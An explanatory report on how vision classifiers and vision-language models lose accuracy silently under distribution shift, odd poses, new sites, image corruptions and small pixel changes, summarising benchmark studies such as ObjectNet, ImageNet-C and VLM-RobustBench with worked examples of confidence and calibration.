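# Silent degradation of vision models under environmental shifts and small pixel changes

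## What does it mean for a vision model to fail silently?

A vision model fails silently when it gives a wrong output, or becomes less accurate, and no signal available to the people relying on it reveals the problem. A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a label, a box around an object, or an answer in words. Carmakers use these models to find pedestrians, hospitals use them to sort X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, and armed forces use them to search aerial photographs for vehicles. The models can be very accurate on images like those in their training data. They can lose much of that accuracy when the weather, the camera, the viewpoint or a few pixel values change, while still returning a label and a percentage in the same format.

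Ordinary software often signals when it fails. For example, a function that receives text where it needs a number stops with an error message. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts this with machine-learning systems, which "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change. A photograph taken in fog is still a valid grid of numbers, so a vision model processes it without an error and returns an answer.

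### From pixels to confidence

A vision model receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue). The layers of the network condense this grid into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. ViT-B/16, a common image classifier, produces 768 features, according to Shin and Kim (2026) in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. A last layer then computes a score for each class the model can predict. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes. For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight specific to that class, adds up the products and adds a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

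Raw scores have no fixed scale, so classifiers usually convert them into percentages with the softmax formula, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The largest percentage is the model's confidence.

A model with three classes might score an image of a pedestrian 6 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "signpost". The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the model's confidence in "pedestrian" is 403.4 divided by 413.5, or 97.6%. If fog or an odd camera angle reorders the scores, so that "signpost" gets the 6 and "pedestrian" the 1, the calculation is the same and the model returns "signpost" with 97.6% confidence. Someone who sees only the label and the percentage cannot tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

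Softmax also depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of −4, −8 and −9 give the top class 97.6%, just as 6, 2 and 1 do. High confidence therefore means that one class scored well above the others. It doesn't necessarily mean that the image looks much like that class. And because the percentages must add up to 100, they leave no room for "none of these". Sun and Lampert (2019) point out in *KS(conf)* that a standard classifier will predict one of its known labels for any input. The example model would label an image of a horse as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a signpost.

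A confidence of 97.6% means that the answer is right 97.6% of the time only if the model is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration to mean that, among all predictions with confidence p, the share of correct ones is p. Of 100 predictions at 80%, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so engineers can't check it on a single image, and to check it on a group they need to know the right answers. They have to do this for each model, since Guo and colleagues found modern networks overconfident even on ordinary test images.

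Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and text together and answer in text, with no fixed list of classes. But they typically join a language model to an image network of the kind described here (Gupta and Passerone, 2025, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*), and errors in the image network carry over into the model's answers.

### What a test score predicts

Engineers train a classifier on labelled images, using a program that adjusts the model's weights so that the correct label of each image gets a higher probability. The correct label is called the ground truth. It usually comes from a person and can depend on judgment. In one collection of lung scans, four raters had each scored how malignant a nodule looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, counted a nodule as malignant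 when its average score was above 2. With a different cut-off, some of a model's correct answers would have counted as wrong.

After training, engineers run the model on a separate set of labelled images, the test data, and count how often it is right. Sun and Lampert give two conditions for this count to predict accuracy in use. The test images must reflect the situation in which the model will work, and they must not have been used in training, since a model can memorise the answers to its training images.

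Test accuracy is a reliable estimate only for images like those in the test set. If a model is right on 93% of 10,000 test images, the margin of error for further images from the same source is about half a percentage point either way. That margin does not apply to images from elsewhere, just as the margin of error in a poll of one city does not apply to the vote in another. A larger test set from the same source would shrink the margin but would not solve this problem. According to Sun and Lampert, even a system with 100% accuracy under the expected conditions can fall to chance level or worse outside them.

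When a vision model is in use, the ground truth is usually missing, since there would be little reason to run the model if someone already had the right answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes deployment as the stage at which a model makes predictions on "new, unlabeled data samples".

### Shifts, corruptions and attacks

A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train and test a model and the images it receives in use. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of image appears, so it can shift even when every image is of a familiar kind. Sun and Lampert imagine a classifier that identifies products in a supermarket. The distribution shifts when a new product reaches the shelves, and also when customers buy only the cheap products for a week. Gupta and Passerone distinguish semantic shifts, where objects of new classes appear, from covariate shifts,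 where known objects appear in a new setting, such as rainy streets for a model trained on sunny ones.

Rabanser and colleagues note that the data in real systems shift constantly and that many of these shifts do no harm. An operator who learns that the images have changed therefore still does not know whether the model's answers have become worse.

Two narrower terms describe changes to an individual image. A corruption is a change that nobody designed to mislead the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, simulated 15 kinds, most with everyday causes such as low light, a moving camera, frost on a lens, fog or JPEG compression. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural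 networks*, showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make an image network misclassify a picture. NIST credits a second group with independently finding a similar method that year.

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruptions from adversarial perturbations by how robustness to each is measured. For corruptions, they use the model's average accuracy over the changes it is likely to meet. For adversarial perturbations, the usual measure is accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit, chosen for that particular classifier. A model can do well on average and badly in the worst case, because natural noise is unlikely to match the specific pattern that causes the error.

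Two questions sort most cases: did anyone intend to change the model's answer, and can a person see the change?

| | A person can see the change | A person cannot see the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody intended to change the answer** | Fog, snow, motion blur, an unusual viewpoint | Different decoding software, slight sensor noise |
| **Someone intended to change the answer** | Adversarial patch: a printed pattern that makes a model miss or misplace an object | Adversarial perturbation |

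Vision models can fail because of image changes that a person would not notice. *SysNoise* (2023) found that three common software libraries turn the same image file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some of them use a faster, approximate method of decompression. Accuracy dropped when a model was trained with one library and used with another. Predictions can also change when the software and device stay the same. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) describes two photographs of a water bottle, taken about a second apart with a phone that nobody touched in between. The photographs looked identical, but the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

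The table's categories are not sharply separated. A hospital that buys a new scanner changes its images on purpose but doesn't mean to mislead the model, so the purchase belongs in the upper row. Visibility is also a matter of degree, and people can see a change without realizing that it matters. A radiologist may notice that the new scans look a little blurrier and have no reason to think that the software now makes more mistakes.

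### One image, or the whole stream

A vision model can fail silently on a single image. Bungert and colleagues define a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, which means the score meant to catch the classifier's errors fails to flag this one. In one example, they held back the skin lesion images from one New York cancer centre and trained a model on images from other sources. Some malignant lesions from the New York centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. In those respects they resembled benign lesions, and the model classified them as benign with high confidence.

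This definition is easiest to understand from how operators use confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) starts with a network that is right 93% of the time and "often very sure of itself" in the other 7%. A system using such a network must also decide whether to accept each prediction or pass the image to a person or a slower model. It usually accepts predictions whose confidence is above a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the system would accept the misread pedestrian at 97.6% but send an error at 70% to a person.

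Vision models do make errors with this much confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed perturbations for images of handwritten digits. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% (the match with the example above is a coincidence). The changes were large, shifting pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily.

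Good calibration does not solve the problem of silent failure, according to Bungert and colleagues. If a perfectly calibrated model labels 1,000 images at 97.6% confidence, 24 of the labels are wrong, and all 24 pass a threshold of 95%. Conversely, a model that gives every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong answer 55% may be badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 58% would catch all its errors. A threshold protects the operator from individual silent errors when wrong answers score lower than right ones, whatever the exact scores are.

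This definition has a gap, though, because it assumes that someone uses the confidence score. If an application displays only the label, an error at 40% confidence is as silent for its user as one at 97.6%. Cidon and colleagues found that most of the images on which phones disagreed had low confidence scores. A threshold could have caught many of those errors, but a user who sees only the label "bubble" can't tell that the score was low.

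Silent failure can also happen across a whole stream of images. Suppose the accuracy of the 93% model drops to 80% after a change of camera, so that 13 more images in every hundred get a wrong label. Each label still looks like those from the month before, so the drop is visible only in the error rate over many images. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, nobody can compute that rate directly without ground truth for the new images.

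Silent failures can go undetected for weeks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented incidents with AI systems of all kinds, most of them outside vision, and classed 19 as silent. The median time to detection was 72 hours overall, but 720 hours, or a month, in the five cases where the evaluation of the system was itself at fault, all of them silent. These figures illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is, because five cases are very few and the collection favours incidents serious enough to reach courts and regulators.

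### Visible failure, and who would see it

When a failure is visible, the operator knows there is something to check. The model may abstain, meaning it declines to answer and passes the image on. The output may be missing because the camera has lost its connection or the program has crashed. A separate monitor may also raise an alarm. Sun and Lampert designed theirs only to alert a person, who can then look for the cause, and not to change the classifier's behaviour. Visible failures still take time to deal with, and the model may abstain on an image it would have labelled correctly.

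An object detector can fail silently by leaving out a box. When it misses a pedestrian, it returns the image without a box, exactly as it would for an empty road, so the output doesn't show that anything went wrong.

Whether a failure counts as silent depends on who the operator is and what information they receive. In a car, the operator is the driver, as in the Tesla crashes that US regulators have investigated, or the company running the fleet if the car is driverless. A low confidence score may go to other software before it reaches a person. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a car's detection network has low confidence about an obstacle, the car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. In a clinic, the operator is the radiologist or dermatologist who reads the model's output next to the image, and Guo and colleagues suggest passing control to the doctor when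 a diagnostic network's confidence is low. The hospital is also an operator, and the only one in a position to notice a decline across thousands of patients. In an analysis cell, a small team that studies satellite or drone pictures, the operator is the analyst who decides which of the marked objects deserve a closer look. If the software also selects which pictures the analyst opens, no one may ever see a vehicle that the software misses.

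## How much accuracy is lost on unusual objects, angles and surroundings?

In 2019, leading image classifiers lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on photographs of ordinary household objects in unusual positions and rooms. The best image-text models of 2025 score about as high on those photographs as on standard test images. But smaller models still lose accuracy, and the improvement may not carry over to images that are rare on the web.

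### Household objects in odd positions

The 2019 figure comes from *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues. Most test collections consist of photographs that people chose to share online, so chairs tend to stand upright in dining rooms and face the camera. A model can score well by relying on these patterns, so Barbu and colleagues commissioned new photographs that did not follow them.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, photographed objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object from a short list and received a random room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a random camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone showed the rotation with a box whose faces were labelled, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box into the required position, and the worker lined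 the object up with it. Workers almost never saw an example picture of the object, because it might have steered them towards similar-looking ones.

Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. These cover 313 object classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The pictures are easy in some ways, since the object is usually near the centre and rarely hidden. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

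Barbu and colleagues then tested six ImageNet-trained networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 shared classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest. On both measures, the networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points (written as "40-45%" in the paper) lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, from 2016, had a top-1 accuracy of 29%, which implies roughly 70 to 74% on the matching ImageNet photographs.

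To find the cause of the drop in accuracy, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across conditions. The gap between the best and the worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. These gaps are probably overstated, because they ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 for each of the four rooms. If the network ignored the background completely and was right 30% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms. The effect is smaller for classes that the network almost always gets wrong, but chance could still explain much of the gap between rooms. The total drop of 40 to 45 points does not depend on this ranking.

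### What remains when the object is cut out

Clutter caused part of the drop. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) pointed out that an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several. If a photograph of a mug on a table is labelled "mug", a classifier that answers "table" is marked wrong. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the networks only its contents.

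Accuracy on the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than the original results for whole photographs, which left a drop of 25 to 35 points. When Borji ran his own code on both versions, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. His scores for whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he didn't run the networks on altered copies of each image, a common way to raise scores. He estimated that even if the boxes added 30 points to the published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

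So at least a quarter of the original drop probably reflects the difficulty of picking out the right object in a busy scene. Borji's boxes don't separate the causes cleanly, though, because a box removes both the other objects and most of the background, which ObjectNet was designed to vary.

For a program that labels whole photographs, the accuracy drop is roughly the full one. For a system that first finds each object and crops it out, the drop is closer to Borji's figure, as long as the system finds the object, since nobody draws boxes by hand when a model is in use.

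Borji also found photographs with wrong labels, objects that people could recognise only after careful study, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and dishrags. Some of the remaining errors are therefore due to the test images and labels rather than the models.

### Turning one object

Computer graphics let researchers turn an object and leave everything else the same. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on pictures of each object against a plain background. On 36 common views of each object, its top-1 accuracy was 83.23%, slightly better than on real ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a problem. When the objects were in random poses, the median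 accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

That last number overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also changed the object's place in the frame and its distance from the camera. Many of the objects were far away, and the network did best on close ones. A second experiment avoids this problem. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had recognised and changed one thing at a time to a random value:

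| What changed | Typical share of pictures the network then got wrong |
|---|---|
| Turning left or right | 69% |
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 83% |
| Rolling sideways | 81% |
| Distance from the camera | 81% |
| Shifting left or right in the frame | 42% |
| Shifting up or down in the frame | 49% |

The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically only 8 to 10 degrees. Some of the larger rotations are rare on the road, but a self-driving car that reaches an accident may have to recognise a bus lying on its side.

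A second model would rarely have given the correct label. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and gave them to two other networks trained on ImageNet. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The networks often gave different wrong labels, so comparing their labels could still have exposed many of the errors.

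### The same animals at a new site

Surroundings can affect accuracy even when the objects and the region stay the same. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which are cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the angle. The study used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine sites that were not in the training data.

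| Input to the classifier | Top-1 error at known sites | Top-1 error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cut out of the image | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error rate more than doubled in both cases. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for whole images and about 11 for cut-out animals. The two groups of sites had a similar overall mix of species, so an unfamiliar mix probably doesn't explain the loss.

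New sites affected the detection of animals less than their identification. For two detectors, a standard score that combines missed animals and false alarms fell from about 77 out of 100 at known sites to 71 at new ones. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the most confident detection in each burst of up to five pictures.

More pictures from the same sites would not have closed the gap. When Beery and colleagues quadrupled the number of training images per site, accuracy on cut-out animals at new sites rose by less than three points. The classifier needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new sites that it achieved with 500 at known sites. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to study how well wildlife models transfer between regions.

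### Why the background counts as evidence

Beery and colleagues also ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top five labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", each with at least 97% confidence. The service missed the cow, and its output gave no sign of the error because every label was plausible.

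A made-up classifier shows how the surroundings can change the answer. It has two classes, "cow" and "sea lion", and three features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent: a large brown body, grass and sand. Training has given it these scores:

- cow = 3 × body + 2 × grass
- sea lion = 1 × body + 4 × sand

A photo of a cow in a pasture shows the cow's body and grass, so "cow" scores 5 and "sea lion" scores 1. Softmax converts these scores into 98.2% confidence in "cow". A photo of the same cow on a beach shows its body and sand, so "cow" scores 3 and "sea lion" scores 5, and the classifier returns "sea lion" with 88.1% confidence. The cow's body added 3 points to the cow score in both photos, but the beach photo had no grass to raise that score further, and the sand raised the sea lion score.

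The model learns weights like these because training increases the weight on any feature that helps to predict the label. Suppose that 95 of 100 training photographs of cows show grass, but only 80 show the cow's body clearly, because some cows are far away or half hidden. If few photographs of sea lions show grass, then grass is an excellent clue, and training raises its weight. The clue also works on a test set from the same source, because the cows there also stand on grass. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut because it works on the training and test images but isn't part of what makes the object a cow.

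Models can use poses as shortcuts in the same way. People mostly photograph buses upright and from street level, so a model learns to recognize a bus by the pattern of wheels and windows in that view. Alcorn and colleagues found some support for this when they compared their pictures with ImageNet's training images, which seem to contain few unusual poses.

Each camera-trap site has the same background in every picture and its own mix of species, so a classifier can learn to associate a particular bush with coyotes. This can't fully explain the loss of accuracy at new sites, because the error rate also more than doubled for cut-out animals. The sites also differed in lighting and camera type, with some cameras using infrared at night and others a white flash.

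### How much of the gap has closed?

The classifiers in these studies learned from photographs labelled from a fixed list. Image-text models learn from images and captions, usually billions of pairs from the web. To classify a picture, such a model compares it with the name of each class and picks the name that fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled training examples of the classes. CLIP, from 2021, was an early image-text model of this kind.

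In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report zero-shot top-1 accuracies for their own models and for older ones. In the model names, B means an image network with about 86 million adjustable numbers, L about 300 million and g about a billion.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 68.3% | 55.3% | −13.0 |
| CLIP L/14 | 75.5% | 69.9% | −5.6 |
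| SigLIP 2 B/32 | 74.0% | 66.1% | −7.9 |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 82.5% | 83.0% | +0.5 |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 85.0% | 88.0% | +3.0 |

A second group obtained similar results. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report ObjectNet scores of 85.8% and 87.1% for two versions of a model that scored about 83% on ImageNet.

By this measure, the gap has closed for the largest models, but the comparison is rougher than the one from 2019. The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, whereas Barbu and colleagues compared the same 113 classes on both sides. Picking one name out of 113 is also easier for a zero-shot model than picking one out of 1,000. A higher score on ObjectNet therefore doesn't mean that odd positions make objects easier to recognise. The best model still gets 12 in 100 photographs wrong, against about 5 in 100 for the people in the preliminary test. An operator who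 needs a small, cheap model has to accept a larger loss, because SigLIP 2 B/32 scores 22 points lower on ObjectNet than the largest version.

VLMs vary more. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on images of 51 objects, shown upright and rotated, without a background. They chose between two names for each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

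| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

For the image classifiers, a model would score 67.1% if it knew the answer for about a third of the pictures and guessed the rest. A model's score on upright objects doesn't show how well it will do on rotated ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had perfect scores on upright objects, but GPT-4o got 15% of the rotated ones wrong and Gemini about 2%.

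The rotated pictures were harder than a random sample would have been, because Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of them from pictures that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. They used its wrong answer as the alternative name. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged 80%, still far below the people's score. In earlier work, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses, a much lower rate than that of the classifier Alcorn and colleagues tested in 2018, though Alcorn's random poses also varied the distance.

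People also misidentify objects in odd poses. When Ollikka and colleagues showed the rotated pictures for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, people's accuracy fell to 69.8%. But they made different mistakes from the networks. All the classifiers labelled one rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people could tell from its overall structure that it wasn't one.

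The VLMs in that study date from 2024. More recent tests suggest that current VLMs can often recognise rotated things but reason poorly about the rotation itself. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve VLMs averaged 87.8% at detecting whether an object had rotated between two views, and the strongest were nearly perfect, but the models could not reliably estimate how far it had turned. A simple calculation on the models' internal features estimated the rough angle much better than their own answers did, so part of the problem is that the models make poor use of information they already have. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), VLMs could recognise an image that was already upside down but failed to predict what an upright image would look like after a half turn.

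Robots need to work out where objects are even when a camera hangs at an unusual angle. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) turned most of the camera images in a set of robot scenes upside down and asked VLMs about the positions of objects. The stronger models were sensitive to the orientation, while the scores of some smaller models hardly changed. Those smaller models had already done badly on the upright images, scoring about 7 to 9% on one of the tasks, so they had little accuracy to lose and their steady scores don't show that they were more robust.

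### Accuracy on the line

Someone choosing a model usually knows its accuracy on a standard test but not on unusual images. The two are closely related. Barbu and colleagues found that newer networks with higher ImageNet scores also scored higher on ObjectNet, although the gap between the two scores stayed about the same. On a graph of accuracy on shifted images against standard accuracy, similar models tend to fall close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line".

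From the smallest SigLIP 2 model to the largest, ImageNet accuracy rises by 11 points and ObjectNet accuracy by about 22, so each extra point on the standard test comes with roughly two on the test with unusual images. Most of the sizes in between roughly follow this trend.

A model can also lie above or below the line for other models. Its vertical distance from the line is a better measure of robustness than the shifted score alone, because it separates models that cope better with unusual images from models that are better at everything. Tschannen and colleagues list two models of the same size, SigLIP and DFN, that both score 76.2% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, SigLIP scores 70.7% and DFN scores 63.2%. A buyer who looked only at ImageNet would consider them equal and could lose 7.5 points on ObjectNet by choosing DFN.

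The line is therefore useful for ranking models of the same family, but a line for household objects has no obvious bearing on X-rays.

### Better generalisation, or fewer unfamiliar images?

ObjectNet scores may have risen because newer models generalise better, relying more on the object and less on its usual pose and surroundings. Another possible explanation is that their training sets are so large that they contain images similar to most of the test images. SigLIP 2's training collection has ten billion web images, which probably include many objects in unusual places, such as mugs on bathroom floors or cows on beaches.

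If the models generalise better, operators should see some of the improvement on images that are rare online, such as pictures from a new type of medical scanner or a military drone. They have little reason to expect the same improvement if the test images have merely become familiar.

Several results suggest that accuracy depends on how familiar the object and pose are. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on odd poses of their 30 objects. Its typical error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven others. The network had learned what particular objects look like from all sides, and very little of that applied to other objects. However, 30 objects is a tiny training set by current standards, and AlexNet dates from 2012.

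The comparison between SigLIP and DFN also suggests that the choice of training images matters, though the two models differ in other ways too. DFN's training images were selected with a filter tuned on ImageNet and two other standard collections. Such a filter probably favours ordinary views, which would help more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet.

The number of training images alone does not explain the improvement. SWAG, one of the classifiers that Ollikka and colleagues tested, had learned from 3.6 billion Instagram images, but its accuracy still fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. If familiarity explains the improvement, the variety of the training images must matter more than their number. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini did so well because it processes images differently or because it was trained on different data.

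The best evidence for better generalisation comes from experiments that keep the training images the same. Bolya and colleagues trained a series of models on one set of 2.3 billion image-text pairs, changing the training method step by step. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over six tests that included ObjectNet. Training at a higher image resolution towards the end raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average by 1.4. Changing how the model encodes the position of each part of the image added 0.3 and 0.9 points. These gains can't be due to the test images becoming more familiar, because all the models learned from the same images.

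Bolya and colleagues also cropped the training images at random, varied their brightness and colour, and flipped some left to right. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 2.4 points. This gain fits both explanations, because the altered copies required no new photographs but made the training images more varied.

These results suggest that both explanations are partly right, but that variety in the training data accounts for more of the improvement. With the data fixed, each improvement in training methods adds a few points at most, while the best ObjectNet scores have risen by tens of points since 2019. An operator whose images are of a kind common on the web can expect most of that gain. For specialised images, the older studies may still be the better guide to what happens when the pose or site changes.

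## How much is lost to weather, cameras and image processing?

The accuracy a vision model loses on damaged images depends heavily on the type of damage, and the images that look worst to a person are often not the ones that cause the most errors. In a 2026 test of open vision-language models, darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a slight frosted-glass effect lowered it by 8.1. Cameras and software also change images in ways that hardly anyone sees. After a software upgrade on four breast-screening machines in Scotland, the share of women that an AI program would have called back for more tests roughly tripled.

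### The first standard test

The usual test of vision models on damaged images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 simulated corruptions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from the training images. This produced 75 altered versions of each photograph. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how networks perform on kinds of damage that were absent from their training.

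They scored each network against AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. For fog, for example, they added up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divided the total by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%) but 77% as many on average over the 15 corruptions, so it lost about half of its advantage on damaged images. Relative to AlexNet, it did best on changes in brightness (57%) and worst on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass (89%), and elastic warping, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture (85%).

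These networks are now old, but glass blur and warping are still among the most harmful changes for models built since.

### The same questions with 133 kinds of damage

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports a similar test on 11 open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest commercial systems.

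The researchers altered the images in 49 ways. Forty-two of these, such as fog, noise, blur, rotation and compression, came in mild, medium and severe versions. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off, for a total of 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten options each.

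Only the images changed, not the questions or answer options. The loss is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on altered ones. If a model answers 782 of the 869 MMBench questions correctly with clean images (90.0%) and 747 with foggy ones (86.0%), fog lowers its accuracy by 4 points. One point is about nine questions, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

The main results are averages over nine models that answered directly. The other two were "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning first.

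| Change to the image | Average loss on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 |
| Darkening to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 |
| Conversion to black and white | 3.2 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours, as in a photographic negative | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |
| Severe elastic warping | about 25 |
| Sixfold enlargement | about 31 |

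Flipping images upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions did. The largest single drop was 33.9 points, for one of the Molmo models on enlarged images.

Saxena and colleagues also asked the models the questions without any images. The models still answered about 41% of the MMBench questions correctly, by guessing or from the wording, compared with 88% with clean images. Sixfold enlargement therefore removed about two thirds of the accuracy gained from having an image.

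In 80% of the combinations of a model and a mild corruption, the model lost at most one point on MMBench. Even among the severe versions, a quarter lowered the score by at most one point, while one in ten lowered it by more than 10.

On MMBench, none of the simulated weather corruptions (fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter on the lens) was among the five most harmful for any model, at any strength. Severe fog therefore lowered scores by no more than about 6 points for the largest Qwen model and about 13 for the most sensitive InternVL models. But MMBench consists of general questions about pictures, and answering them through artificial haze is easier than spotting a barely visible pedestrian on a foggy road.

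The 1.6-point loss from darkening may be too low. A more detailed breakdown lists a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models. If both figures were right, the other six models would have lost only about 0.4 points on average, even though darkening turned more of their correct answers into wrong ones than it did for the Qwen models. Even a 4.0-point loss is well below the 7.0 points that the Qwen models lost to mild glass blur.

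Model size was a poor predictor of robustness. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the 133 settings. An InternVL model with about as many parameters as the smallest Qwen lost that much in 9.8% of them. The model families also had different weaknesses. Severe shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in low light, lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points but Qwen's by only 5.1.

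Losses on MMMU-Pro were generally smaller because the models relied less on the images there. Removing the image lowered their scores by only 12 points on average. The smallest Qwen model's average score even rose slightly with the altered images, which probably means it made little use of the images.

Reasoning at length didn't protect the models against enlarged images. The larger of the two thinking models answered 50.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the version of the same size that answers directly. Sixfold enlargement lowered the thinking model's score by 23.1 points and the other's by about 9. The thinking model may have lost more because it had been getting more information from the images.

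### Are the largest losses real?

The largest figures are open to doubt. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so a 31-point loss is surprising. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its width and height discards most of the detail, yet the loss was only 5 to 10 points, depending on the model family. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss from enlarging to the artificial pixels it adds between the original ones.

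Another possible explanation is that their program enlarged each picture and then cropped it to its original size. The paper doesn't say whether it did. If it did, only one thirty-sixth of the scene would have been left, and the models would have failed because the relevant part was usually missing. Until someone checks this, the result doesn't show that ordinary enlargement is dangerous. The 25-point loss from elastic warping doesn't have this problem, so it is a safer figure for the worst case.

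The researchers scored the altered images against the original answer key, which is sometimes wrong for flipped or colour-inverted images. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, a left-right flip changes the correct answer, and a model that describes the flipped picture correctly gets no credit. Inversion likewise changes the answers to questions about colour. Some of the 7 to 10 points lost are therefore probably correct answers marked as wrong. Blur, noise and darkening don't change the correct answer to most questions, so their figures are easier to interpret.

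### Why looking at the picture is not enough

Filtering out pictures that look bad may be a poor way to protect a vision system. If its model behaves like those in this test, the filter would reject dark pictures that the model handles nearly as well as bright ones, and accept pictures with a slight glass blur, on which the model makes many more mistakes.

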